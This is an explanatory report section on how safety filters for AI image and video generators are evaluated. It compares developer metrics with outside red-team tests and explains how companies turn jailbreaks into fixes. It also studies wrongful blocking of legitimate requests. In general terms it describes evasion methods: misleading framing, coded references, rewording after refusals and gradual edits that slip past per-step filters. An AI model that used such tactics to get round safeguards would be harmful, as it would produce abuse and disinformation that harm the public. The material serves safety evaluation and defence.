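Recall measures the filters alone, while the share of safe results measures the whole system, including the model, so the two figures can lead to different conclusions. In thinking mode, recall was only 87.5%, so the filters appeared to be three times as likely to miss a violation as in standard mode. But the share of safe results was 99.2%, about the same as in standard mode, because the model produced far fewer violations in thinking mode.

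OpenAI's evaluators used to put more emphasis on whether content matched a policy category, but now focus on whether harmful content would reach a user. In its September 2026 test of ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI sorted the result of every adversarial prompt into one of three outcomes.

| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5, Sunburst version | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
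| Images 2.5, Flare version | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

The share of prompts that led to an unsafe image being shown fell by a third, from 1.64% with the older model, Images 2.0, to 1.09% with Sunburst. The difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which is designed for comparing two systems on the same prompts. It counts only the prompts on which one system succeeded and the other failed, and measures whether one system did better on them more often than chance would explain. There were few such prompts because both systems showed few unsafe images. The results for sexual content, for instance, would fit a set of 193 prompts with one unsafe image from Sunburst and four from Images 2.0. For wrongdoing, such as help with crime, Sunburst did slightly worse than Images 2.0, but not significantly so.

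Figures from different test sets are even harder to compare. Images 2.0 showed an unsafe image for 0.9% of prompts in its own April test but for 1.64% in September. The later prompts may have been harder, or the grading stricter. OpenAI's direct comparison suggests that the newer model, Sunburst, was at least as safe as Images 2.0, but comparing Sunburst's 1.09% with the April figure would make it look less safe.

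Outcomes are closer than recall to what the public cares about, but reporting them this way leaves out false blocks. The Sora 2 card included the share of permitted videos that passed, whereas neither of the 2026 image cards has an equivalent figure. A "safe image" may also be useless to someone with a legitimate request if the model changed the image's subject to avoid a violation.

### Why live results differ

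OpenAI warned in both image cards that the prompts were deliberately difficult and did not represent normal use. Most users never try to get a forbidden image, so the share of all requests that produce one should be much lower than 1%. The filters' recall is not necessarily higher in normal use, because while some real violations are obvious and easy to block, others come from people who keep trying until something works.

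People can adapt to a filter, which a test on a fixed set of prompts doesn't capture. Suppose a filter blocks 96% of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 56% chance of getting at least one forbidden video. In practice, one person's attempts are not independent, and a service may suspend the account before the twentieth. Even so, recall on single prompts is a poor measure of how well a service resists a persistent user.

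The model and its users also change after the test. A new upload feature can bring in content that the test never covered, and a joke or a news event can make thousands of people request similar videos in one weekend. The videos in the Sora 2 test came from the version without refusals, so they may have been more explicit than the public model's. More explicit videos should be easier for an output filter to recognise, so the published recall may be too high for the milder violations that users generated.

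Companies can measure precision on live traffic by having people review a sample of blocked content. Recall is much harder to measure. In the example with one million requests, the 40 missed violations would be scattered among about 961,000 videos that passed, and a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of them.

In November 2026, OpenAI published some live results comparing a new classifier for child sexual abuse images with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse. This comparison avoids an artificial mix of images, but it doesn't measure how many abusive images both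 tools missed.

Companies that tried the classifier early reported their own figures. At fal, which hosts image and video models for developers, reviewers confirmed previously unknown abuse material in 72% of high-confidence flags. The video service invideo AI banned a user in one of every four flagged cases. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualised children. These percentages can't be ranked because they measure different things. The figure from fal is the precision of high-confidence flags, while SafetyKit's is recall for one type of content. The ban rate at invideo AI depends partly on the company's rules for banning users.

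The classifier's model card (OpenAI, 2026) also separates offline from live evaluation, and has sections on performance across demographic groups and on interpreting precision in live use. Sora's under-18 test had no breakdown by race, although OpenAI knew such models could be biased.

### What companies disclose

Published accuracy figures are rare for tools that find new abuse images. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed the November card as an exception. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counted fewer than five commercial classifiers of this kind and argued that their makers had little incentive to publish rigorous tests. Customers can't easily switch, and outsiders can't legally collect the images they would need to run their own tests.

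The legal obstacle doesn't apply to most other kinds of content, yet video companies still disclose very different amounts.

| System | Figures for missed violations | Figures for wrongly blocked content | Size of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, December 2024 | Nudity, election deception, under-18s | Election deception and under-18s only | About 200, about 500 and 4,974 |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | Six categories | Six categories | "Thousands" of prompts, no breakdown |
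| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | Overall, for each layer | None | 3,112 prompts |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | Unsafe images shown, by policy area | None | Not disclosed |
| Runway's visual classifier, October 2024 | Overall | Overall | Not disclosed |
| Veo 2, Veo 3, Veo 3.1 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash | None | None | Not disclosed |

Runway's figures date from October 2024, before it released its current models. Ghadiyaram reported an F1 score of 83% for the company's classifier, compared with 70% for the best outside service it had tested. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.8% of permitted items, and the outside service 5.6%. Together with the recall of 88%, these numbers imply that the classifier's precision was about 79% and that roughly one in ten test items was a violation. If only one in a thousand items were a violation, the same classifier's precision would be about 3%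 and its F1 score about 6%. The comparison between the two services is still useful because the test was the same for both, but the 83% can't be compared with an F1 score measured on another company's data.

Precision depends on how many of the test prompts are violations. OpenAI reported a precision of 88.80% for Sora's election filter without stating how many of the 500 or so test prompts were violations. If half of them were, the filter wrongly flagged about 12% of the permitted ones. That rate would be high for a service where few people ask for election videos, though OpenAI may have deliberately made the permitted prompts hard to tell from violations.

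OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a score for each of the 13 categories in the Moderation API's classifier, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The scores summarise performance across all thresholds, so they don't show how many violations the classifier misses at the threshold a product uses. They also cover only text, although six of the categories accept images too.

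OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives published F1 scores of 82.8% and 81.3% on two sets of text for Safety Reasoner, the company's internal policy-reading model. These scores also don't measure how well the model recognised violations in Sora 2's videos.

Google describes its testing process in more detail than its results. Its *Veo 2 Model Card* (2025) states that a group outside the development team ran some of the safety tests and that a governance council reviewed the results before release. The tests found "low violation rates" in every area of content policy when the filters were on. Google didn't define "low", and the difference between 0.1% and 5% would be large for a service with millions of users.

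Google was vaguer in the Veo 3 card, writing that it had found policy violations and mitigated "specific issues" before launch, but not how many violations remained. For Gemini Omni Flash, Google DeepMind listed the kinds of tests it ran, including automated red teaming, but gave no results. Some secrecy is defensible, since a figure for each category could show attackers where the filters are weakest. OpenAI accepted that risk when it published the Sora 2 table, and a single overall rate would reveal much less to attackers.

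Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) gives exact figures for video quality but not for safety. It reports that the model won 54.6% of comparisons with Veo 3.1 Fast on 1,000 text prompts, and 47.2% on 646 prompts that included an image. On safety, the card states only that the company saw no "safety regression" compared with Veo 3.1, and it gives no rate for either model.

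## What do independent tests find?

Journalists, campaign groups and academics have tested video generators through ordinary accounts, without access to the companies' filters or logs. These tests can show what a user would have received for a given request on a given day, but they can't measure a filter's recall. Several groups tested Sora 2 soon after its launch, but their methods differ so much that ranking their percentages makes little sense.

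### False news, hate and public figures

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested whether Sora 2 would make footage to support false news stories. On 14 October 2025, two analysts took the 20 false claims that had most recently spread online, after excluding six about named public officials because OpenAI's policy was to refuse videos of public figures. They entered each claim as a plain statement and reworded it up to twice if Sora refused. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, report that Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 at the first attempt and five of the other nine after rewording.

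Most of the videos imitated news broadcasts. One showed a Coca-Cola spokesperson withdrawing from a Super Bowl sponsorship that the company didn't have. Five of the claims came from Russian influence operations, and Sora made videos for all five.

NewsGuard tested only twenty claims, so even if it had drawn them at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. But the test shows that blocking public figures offers little protection against false news, because many false stories need only an anonymous official or a bystander.

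On 10 October, the analysts got Sora to generate a man resembling Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, from a description that didn't name him. The same prompt failed on several accounts on 15 and 16 October, so OpenAI had probably fixed this flaw.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, gave the same 50 hateful prompts to four video generators between 11 August and 6 October 2025. According to ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*, Sora 2 refused 30 of them, Veo 3 refused 10, Hedra's Character-3 refused 2 and the first Sora refused none.

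Many of the prompts used coded references. For instance, all four tools generated a cartoon of a child whose shirt praised "764", the name of a network that exploits children. A filter that doesn't connect the number with the network would have no basis for blocking it. Sora 2 also added a line in which the child called 764 the best number ever, although nobody had asked for dialogue.

Sora 2 refused several prompts that ADL had sent OpenAI after testing Sora earlier in the year. OpenAI may have improved its filters for hateful content in general, or it may have only addressed the prompts it received.

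The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that Grok allowed all 15 and Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. OpenAI applied much stricter rules to video than to still images. ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half of the figures, while Sora showed people only if they had shared a recorded likeness.

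Testing with simple prompts can also make a service look safer than it is. Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, used more sophisticated methods and made deepfakes on Sora within a day of its release.

According to TechNode, the voice that Seedance 2.0 gave Pan Tianhong quickly raised public concern about forged identities.

### Tests with teenage accounts

In November 2025, Ekō reported that its researchers had made 22 harmful videos with teenage accounts on Sora 2, including one of a young girl snorting a prescription painkiller. Some of the videos showed Black boys as armed or aggressive when the prompt hadn't mentioned race. Ekō's summary doesn't include the number of attempts, so a failure rate can't be calculated from it.

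The findings about Sora's feed are arguably more serious. Within minutes of sign-up, the app recommended antisemitic caricatures and violent animations to the test accounts, although OpenAI meant to keep the feed suitable for teenagers. A teenager could see these just by opening the app, without typing a prompt like those that produced the 22 videos.

Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media for families, rated Sora 2 an "Unacceptable Risk" for teenagers because it had relatively few safety features. The group later tested Grok with teenage accounts, from November 2025 to 22 January 2026. TechCrunch's *‘Among the worst we’ve seen’* reports that the test covered the app, the website and the Grok account on X, and also included Kids Mode and the image and video features. Testing all three places made sense because X's January restrictions had not covered all of them. A risk rating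 like the one for Sora 2 combines many judgements. It may help a parent choose an app, but it doesn't measure how often a filter fails.

### Public benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a fixed method of scoring, so that different researchers can compare models. The first public safety benchmark for text-to-video models appears to be T2VSafetyBench, which Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *T2VSafetyBench*, based on the usage policies of AI companies and a survey of safety practitioners. It has 12 categories:

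- pornography, borderline pornography, violence, gore and disturbing content
- public figures, discrimination, political sensitivity and misinformation
- illegal activities, and copyright and trademark infringement
- temporal risk, where each frame looks harmless but the sequence does not

The benchmark contains 4,400 prompts. The team selected 2,325 from a large collection of real users' prompts, had GPT-4 write 1,230, and produced the other 845 with automated jailbreak methods. They generated four videos for each prompt, took one frame per second, and gave the frames to GPT-4 along with the prompt and a definition of the harm. GPT-4 gave each video a score from 0% to 100%, and the team counted a video as unsafe if it scored above 50%.

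To check these decisions, 60 volunteers watched the full videos, and at least three of them judged each one. For some of the categories, the table gives the share of videos that the volunteers considered unsafe. Gen-2 is an early Runway model, and Open-Sora is an open model unrelated to OpenAI's Sora.

| | Pika | Gen-2 | Stable Video Diffusion | Open-Sora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filters | Prompt only | Output only | Both | None |
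| Pornography | 30.4% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 49.8% |
| Gore | 91.1% | 4.0% | 24.3% | 61.8% |
| Violence | 65.6% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 95.2% |
| Public figures | 96.4% | 100.0% | 82.5% | 87.2% |
| Temporal risk | 90.6% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Average of all 12 categories | 59.0% | 40.9% | 46.8% | 52.1% |

The two models with output filters produced almost no pornography, which supports checking the finished video. But the models also differed in other ways, so the filters may not explain the whole gap.

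Pika had a prompt filter and Open-Sora had no filter at all, yet Pika's average was worse. Miao and colleagues attribute this partly to Pika's ability to generate complicated movements and changes over time. The other three models were too weak to produce most of the temporal risks. A low score on the benchmark can therefore mean that a model has good safeguards or that it can't follow the prompt, and the second kind of protection disappears as models improve.

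All four models are long out of date, so the percentages don't describe current services. The scoring method is also out of date. Miao and colleagues considered one frame per second enough because AI-generated videos changed slowly in 2024, but a newer model can show forbidden content for a fraction of a second, which that sampling rate could miss.

Later benchmarks cover kinds of input and output that T2VSafetyBench left out. SafeGen-Bench (2026) uses 392 pairs of images and text prompts to test five models that animate a starting image. Multi2AV-Safety, the 2026 study in which AI judges often disagreed, covers videos with sound.

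### What repeated tests reveal

A single test can't show whether a company's safeguards are improving. In 2024, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate got election disinformation from four image generators in 41% of cases (*Fake Image Factories*). Comparing that figure with a later result from different prompts and tools would show almost nothing about whether safeguards had improved.

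Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, asked popular AI tools for deceptive images, video and audio about elections. Every tool they tested produced convincing fakes. In October, shortly before the US midterm elections, they ran the image prompts again on six image generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) concludes that only one company had made real safety improvements. The retest covered only still images, so it doesn't show whether the same companies' video filters had changed.

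*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports the main changes since the first round of tests. ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in that round but now consistently responded to prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images. *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Gemini's images had become more realistic but still carried an invisible watermark, and that the other three generators had changed little.

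Someone who tested Meta AI only in October would have found a gap but wouldn't have known it was new. Companies often replace their models, and a new model can unintentionally lack a safeguard that the old one had.

In the first round, two versions of ChatGPT also behaved differently. The slower version labelled a fake government memo as fictional and refused to remove the label, while the faster version removed it on request. By October, the faster version produced a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused altogether.

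In the same month, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported less favourable results for OpenAI, whose new image generator produced images supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The Brennan Center's prompts concerned matters such as ballots and official memos, so OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards against election fraud but not against false claims about candidates. The two groups may also have tested different versions.

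Repeating old prompts is the only way to make a direct comparison, but a company can block the published prompts without fixing the wider problem. A better retest would add new prompts on the same subjects. If a service refused only the original prompts, the improvement would be narrow.

### Why developers and outside testers get such different results

In a September 2026 study, attempts to get forbidden videos from three commercial services succeeded 62% to 78% of the time on average. OpenAI reported that Sora 2's filters caught between 95% and more than 99% of violations, depending on the category. These figures measure different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

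The choice of prompts probably matters most. A developer's test set is supposed to represent a whole category, whereas outside testers often look for requests that a filter handles badly. Sora 2's filter for extremism and hate had a recall of 96.82%. If coded references like "764" made up 3% of OpenAI's test videos in that category, the filter could have missed all of them and still had a recall of 97%. ADL used many such references, and Sora 2 accepted 40% of ADL's prompts.

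A NewsGuard test of voice assistants, which used 20 false claims, shows how much the wording of a request can affect the results. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*, ChatGPT repeated the claims in 5% of cases when asked a neutral question and in 50% when asked for a radio script containing the falsehood. Gemini's rates were 5% and 45%. A developer and a critic could therefore publish very different figures for the same product, both of them accurate.

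Outside testers can also try again after a refusal, which raised NewsGuard's success rate with Sora 2 from 55% to 80%. But repeated attempts can't explain the whole difference between NewsGuard's results and OpenAI's. If a filter missed 4% of violations at random, someone who tried three times would succeed only about 12% of the time. NewsGuard succeeded far more often than that on the first attempt, so either its prompts differed from those in OpenAI's test or OpenAI would not have counted the videos as violations.

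Results also depend on who judges the videos. In T2VSafetyBench, GPT-4 rated 73.4% of Pika's videos in the "disturbing content" category unsafe, while the volunteers rated 97.8% unsafe. If OpenAI's grader didn't recognise "764", the cartoon wouldn't lower the filter's recall. ADL instead counted how many prompts each tool refused, so a tool got no credit for a video that had little to do with the prompt.

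Partial refusals are especially hard to count. When the Brennan Center asked Runway for an image of someone tampering with postal ballots, Runway produced the scene with ordinary letters instead. A tester could count this as a success because the image no longer suggested fraud. Ahmed considers the protection weak because Gemini put the ballots back when the researchers asked.

Finally, the testers define harm differently. OpenAI's published results for Sora 2 have no category for false news. The company told NewsGuard that its policies prohibited "misleading others through impersonation, scams, or fraud", but whether a fake news broadcast misleads anyone depends on how the user uses it. When NewsGuard tested Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro with 30 false claims, it got an image for every claim on the first attempt. This suggests that Google wasn't trying to block most of this material,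 rather than that its filter failed.

T2VSafetyBench defines unsafe content broadly, counting unauthorised videos of celebrities and brand logos as unsafe. Without the categories for public figures and copyright, the average unsafe rate that volunteers found for Gen-2 would fall from 40.9% to 31.9%.

The developers' figures may be too high, but a high success rate for outside testers isn't enough to prove it. Outside tests are better evidence of what a determined person can get from a service. The developers' tests are more useful for comparing two versions of a filter, since a company can run thousands of identical prompts through both.

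### Users whose requests are wrongly blocked

NewsGuard and ADL used only harmful prompts, so a service that refused everything would have received a perfect score. The most relevant outside research on wrongful blocking covers generative AI tools in general. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, USENIX Security, 2025) examined the moderation policies of 14 online tools and what users wrote about moderation on Reddit.

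The policies described the companies' rules at length but usually gave few details of how the companies applied them. They were also vague about how users could appeal a decision. In the Reddit discussions, the researchers found that the tools often blocked malicious requests, but that moderation mistakes and the poor support that followed frequently frustrated users.

The lack of support makes each mistake worse. When Veo rejected the picture of a grandfather and grandson, the developer could have resolved the matter much sooner with a clear explanation and a working appeal.

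Reddit posts can't show how often wrongful blocks occur. People are more likely to write about a refusal that annoyed them than about a request that worked, and they may leave out the part of the prompt that broke a rule. Other users may give up without telling anyone.

Outside testers could measure the false-block rate with the same ordinary accounts they use to look for harmful content. They would need a set of permitted requests that resemble violations, such as a battle scene for a history lesson or a demonstration of how to check a breast for lumps. Running these alongside the harmful prompts would show whether a service that refused more hateful requests than its competitors was better at recognising hate or just stricter about everything. Such tests would be particularly useful now that OpenAI's system cards for its image generators no longer include this rate.

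### What outsiders can't measure

Outside tests don't show how common misuse is, because the testers decide how many harmful requests to make. NewsGuard's 80% is the share of its 20 claims for which Sora made a video. Only OpenAI had the logs needed to estimate the share of all Sora videos that spread false news, which could have been far below 1% or well above it.

Researchers can instead look for harmful videos that are already circulating, but they may not recognise them. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) found that three leading chatbots failed to identify Sora videos without watermarks as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of cases. NewsGuard tracked false claims about the 2026 midterms and by 26 October had found 432 appearances of 32 claims across 12 platforms. EconoTimes points out that this count doesn't establish how many involved AI.

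A reliable count of fakes still wouldn't measure the damage they do, because a few widely viewed videos would barely change a company's violation rate. In October 2025, NewsGuard identified three viral Sora videos that supposedly showed police detaining and pepper-spraying left-wing protesters. They gained millions of views across X, Instagram and TikTok, and many viewers apparently believed them despite the visible Sora watermark.

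Outsiders usually can't tell which safeguard failed. A user who receives a forbidden video doesn't know whether the prompt filter missed the request, the output filter missed the video, or the company had decided to allow it. Account penalties are also hard to test, because an analyst who enters 20 prompts may finish before the service reacts, whereas someone who makes abusive videos every day might be suspended within a week.

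## How do companies observe jailbreaks and turn them into fixes?

A jailbreak is a request designed to make a system produce content its rules forbid. Every filter lets some through, so companies look for the ones that work and adjust their safeguards. The best-documented case for video is the first Sora, which outside testers and invited artists used for months before its public release.

### From one jailbreak to a fix

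In the earlier example, a pet-care website bans videos of dogs eating chocolate. A user reports a video of a spaniel eating a whole bar. The prompt called the bar "a brown treat", and the filters accepted both the prompt and the video.

Staff first search the logs for similar requests and find 40, from 12 accounts. Grouping them saves work because one fix may cover them all. It also helps staff judge urgency, since a trick used from 12 accounts is probably spreading.

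Engineers then try to reproduce the failure. They have to run each prompt several times, because the model starts each run from different static. If a prompt produces chocolate in three runs out of ten, an engineer who tries it once has a 70% chance of missing the failure. After five runs, that chance falls to 17%.

Once the engineers can reproduce the problem, they add the prompts and reworded versions of them to the test set. They also add permitted requests that look similar, such as a dog eating a brown biscuit, to measure how often these are wrongly blocked.

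The engineers can now compare fixes. They could add "brown treat" to the blocklist, lower the classifier's threshold or retrain the classifier on the new examples. If the classifier reads a written policy, they could also reword the rule. The numbers below are invented.

| Filter | Disguised chocolate blocked (of 50) | Other violations blocked (of 150) | Brown biscuits blocked (of 100) | Other permitted videos blocked (of 700) |
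|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 10 | 144 | 4 | 14 |
| Phrase added to blocklist | 38 | 144 | 61 | 14 |
| Lower threshold | 35 | 148 | 30 | 49 |
| Retrained classifier | 43 | 142 | 9 | 15 |

Retraining works best overall, but the new classifier misses two violations that the old one caught. The engineers would not have noticed this if they had retested only the disguised prompts. Retraining also takes longest, so the company might block the phrase for a few days until the new classifier is ready.

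Even if the retrained classifier had blocked all 50 disguised videos, its true miss rate for such videos could still be as high as about 6%. The engineers should write new disguised prompts for the final test, since the classifier has already learned from the first ones.

OpenAI followed a similar sequence for Sora 2. It turned its red teamers' prompts into the automated test described earlier and tuned the filters based on what they found.

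Retesting many categories at once can produce misleading results. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI compared two new versions of the model with the old one on three outcomes in each of nine policy areas, making 54 comparisons. At the usual cut-off for statistical significance, chance alone could make two or three of these look like real changes. OpenAI marked eight as significant and noted that it had not adjusted for the number of comparisons.

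### Where companies learn about jailbreaks

A user report revealed the spaniel. User reports are one of several sources, and each reveals some problems well but tends to miss others.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Red teams | Flaws that nobody has exploited yet | How often ordinary users would run into them |
| Invited early users | Typical requests, and harmless work that the filters block | Deliberate abuse |
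| Automated log review | Repeated attempts and sudden changes in what people request | Harmful requests that look ordinary |
| User reports | Facts from outside the video, such as a lack of consent | Videos that few people have seen |
| Appeals | Wrongful blocks and suspensions | Violations that got through |
| Outside researchers and bug bounties | Flaws that the company's own testers didn't think of | How common the misuse is |
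| Investigations of organised abuse | Groups of linked accounts, and the use of videos after download | Isolated or small-scale abuse |

Only red teams and early users can provide much evidence before a public launch, because the other sources depend mostly on people already using the service.

### What Sora's red team found

OpenAI had outside red teamers in nine countries test Sora from September to December 2024, and they generated more than 15,000 videos. These tests could reveal what a user might get past the filters. Earlier that year, red teamers had tested a version without the product's safeguards, which could reveal what the model was capable of.

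The red teamers got some sexual requests past the safeguards by placing them in a misleading setting. They also used suggestive or indirect language and left the model to infer the rest.

Over many attempts, the red teamers also learned from refusals which words triggered the safeguards, and they tried other wording. Each refusal gives such a user a little information, which is a good reason for a service to look at a user's attempts together. Red teamers may have had an advantage over ordinary users, since a company has little reason to suspend testers it has invited.

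When a single prompt was not enough, the red teamers made further edits to the most worrying video they had produced so far. A filter that judges each edit separately may accept every step, because each version differs only slightly from the one before. Comparing the latest version with the original would make the overall change much easier to detect.

The tests of uploads revealed gaps in both the input and the output filters. OpenAI made several changes before launch:

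- It added safeguards against the misleading settings that had worked.
- It strengthened the filters on uploads and applied stricter moderation to uploaded images of people.
- It adjusted the prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds.
- It added the red teamers' prompts to its safety tests.

OpenAI did not publish success rates from before and after these changes, so readers can't tell how much each one helped. The company wrote that jailbreaks "sometimes" worked, which could mean a wide range of rates.

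Runway also tests its models before each launch, with people and automated tools. McDowell said the human testers for its live video models would focus on borderline requests, which are the most likely to get past the input check.

### What invited artists could show

OpenAI's other main source of evidence before launch was a group of more than 300 early users from over 60 countries. They made more than 500,000 requests in nine months, an average of about 1,700 each. OpenAI described the program as early access for artists, and had chosen visual artists, designers and film-makers to advise on the model.

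The artists were particularly helpful in showing where strict rules would hinder legitimate work. OpenAI concluded that a storytelling tool needed to allow more on some sensitive subjects than ChatGPT did. For example, the director of a war film may need a convincing battlefield. OpenAI also used the artists' requests to identify where Sora needed tighter limits.

However, the artists were not a random sample of Sora's later users. They were mostly professionals with reputations to protect, OpenAI had invited them, and they presumably wanted to keep their access. Few would have had a reason to humiliate a classmate or impersonate a customer's bank, so inviting another 3,000 artists would have taught OpenAI little more about fraud.

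Artists' requests can also make some risks look more common than they are. A horror director probably requests more blood than the average user, so a company that adjusted its violence filter using artists' requests might prepare too much for gore and too little for harassment.

### What a clean test can rule out

If Sora's testers had tried and failed to produce a particular kind of violation, such as a fake video of a police officer demanding money, that would be reassuring, but it wouldn't prove the violation was impossible.

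If each request has a probability *p* of producing the violation, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For large samples, that chance falls below 5%, a common statistical cutoff, when *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. This is known as the rule of three.

| Requests without a single case | Highest rate that is still plausible | Cases in 10 million videos at that rate |
|---|---|---|
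| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2,000 |
| 500,000 | 6 in a million | 60 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. The calculation also assumes that the testers would recognise every case. If they recognised only half and found none in 500,000 requests, the upper limit would be 12 in a million.

The limit from the red team's 15,000 videos is weaker than it looks because the safeguards changed during the tests. If only the last 3,000 videos came from the version that OpenAI released, finding no violations in them would still be consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 1,000 for that version. But the red teamers were trying to cause violations, so finding no fake police officers in their 15,000 videos is much better evidence than finding none in 15,000 ordinary videos.

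Only about 300 artists made the 500,000 requests. The number of people matters more here than the number of requests, because someone who wants to make fraudulent videos may make hundreds, while most users will never make any. Even if the artists had been chosen at random and none was a fraudster, up to 1% of users could still be fraudsters by the rule of three (3 ÷ 300). On a service with a million users, that would be 10,000 people.

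Finding rare problems requires very large tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one request in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 requests of the relevant kind. A public service can reach that number quickly, but that alone doesn't settle whether it should be released early.

### Finding the jailbreaks that no filter flagged

After launch, companies can search their logs for misuse. OpenAI used software and human reviewers to monitor patterns of use on Sora.

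Online monitoring happens before the user receives the result, and offline monitoring happens afterward. Offline review can use slower and more capable models because nobody is waiting. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI expanded both kinds and used the feedback it had collected to retrain its reasoning monitor. To find biological misuse, OpenAI uses human reviewers and models that are strong in biology to review conversations offline.

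A company most needs to find the jailbreaks that no filter flagged. Reviewers who look only at flagged content will never see these jailbreaks, which are also too rare to find easily in a random sample. A better approach is to review requests that the service accepted after refusing several similar ones from the same user, since the accepted version may have evaded the filters.

In the earlier example, a filter allowed about 961,000 videos, including 40 that were forbidden. Suppose 2,000 of the allowed videos came from users whom the service had just refused at least three times, and these 2,000 included 30 of the 40 forbidden ones. Reviewers who checked the 2,000 would find all 30, provided they recognised them. They would miss the other 10, whose makers may have succeeded at the first attempt with a trick they had read about elsewhere.

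Log review also conflicts with privacy, because prompts and uploads can include family photographs, medical details and unreleased films. OpenAI promises in its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, to monitor use "with privacy safeguards in place". Business customers often want stronger guarantees. OpenAI scans their content for child sexual abuse material by default but exempts customers who meet strict criteria. Exemptions like this, and Amazon's ban on staff access to Nova Reel customers' videos, make it harder to learn about new jailbreaks from those customers.

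### Learning from people outside the company

The logs usually can't show what happens to a video after someone downloads it, but investigators can also start from a video that is already circulating. OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team could use its internal search tool to check whether such a video came from Sora. A match could in principle lead the team to the account and to other videos made by the same person or group. The company was also interested in testing the tool with non-profits and research organisations, which may come across harmful videos sooner. This approach only works if someone finds the video and suspects that it is fake.

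Outside researchers also report jailbreaks. After NewsGuard got Sora to generate a man resembling Zelensky, the same prompt stopped working within days. Some technology companies encourage such reports with bug bounties, which are payments for reporting a flaw privately so that the company can fix it before many people learn of it. A bounty programme usually covers only certain kinds of flaw, so it may not pay for others.

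Researchers who test without an invitation also risk losing their accounts. OpenAI's policies warn that people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access, and an automated system can't easily tell a researcher from an abuser. A company that wants reports from outsiders should therefore give them a way to test without that risk.

### Learning from wrongful blocks

Red teamers and investigators mostly look for harmful content that got through. Companies depend heavily on their users to find harmless content that was blocked. Gao and colleagues, who studied moderation in generative AI tools, recommended involving users more in reports and appeals so that companies could learn from their mistakes. According to the UChicago Data Science Institute's *Moderation at the Crossroads*, they also suggested replacing some blocks with warnings.

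Runway changed its approach to wrongful blocks in November 2026. In March, Runway (2026) had adopted a policy that banned graphic violence and gore, such as dismemberment. It gave instructions for appealing an account suspension but not for contesting a single blocked video. Runway's support page *Why is my input getting content moderated?* stated that staff could not exempt an account or a subject from moderation, whatever the user intended. A film-maker whose sword fight was blocked could do little except reword the prompt.

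On 12 November, Runway revised its rules to state that sword fights, shootouts and horror were acceptable in fiction. gen-ai.news' *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (2026) reports that the company wanted its written rules to match more closely what its filters allowed. Runway also appeared to be responding to film-makers who had found its moderation inconsistent or too strict. It kept its firm limits, including those on gore without context and on sexual content involving minors.

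If the filters already allowed sword fights and the written policy was vague, Runway only had to clarify the policy so that users could plan their work around it. If the filters were blocking sword fights, the new wording wouldn't help until Runway also changed the filters. The March policy banned "graphic violence" without defining it, so users couldn't reliably tell which problem they had.

Changing a rule also changes what counts as an error. Suppose a test set contains 100 videos labelled as forbidden violence, 20 of which show sword fights without gore. The filter blocks 90 of the 100 videos, including 18 of the sword fights, so its recall is 90%. If a new rule allows the sword fights, recall is still 90% (72 of 80), but the 18 blocked sword fights now count as wrongful blocks. The company has to relabel the test set before it can tell whether the filter needs to change.

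Runway also introduced a way to report moderation errors, both when the filter blocks something acceptable and when it allows something it should have blocked. Collecting both kinds helps because complaints about blocks alone would push the company towards looser filters. But like the Reddit complaints discussed earlier, these reports can't show how often the filter wrongly blocks something.

gen-ai.news argues that users' trust will depend on how quickly and openly Runway acts on the reports. It would help if Runway published how many reported blocks it reversed, by category. A high share of reversals for horror, for instance, would suggest that the horror filter was too strict.

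### Content that is illegal to test for

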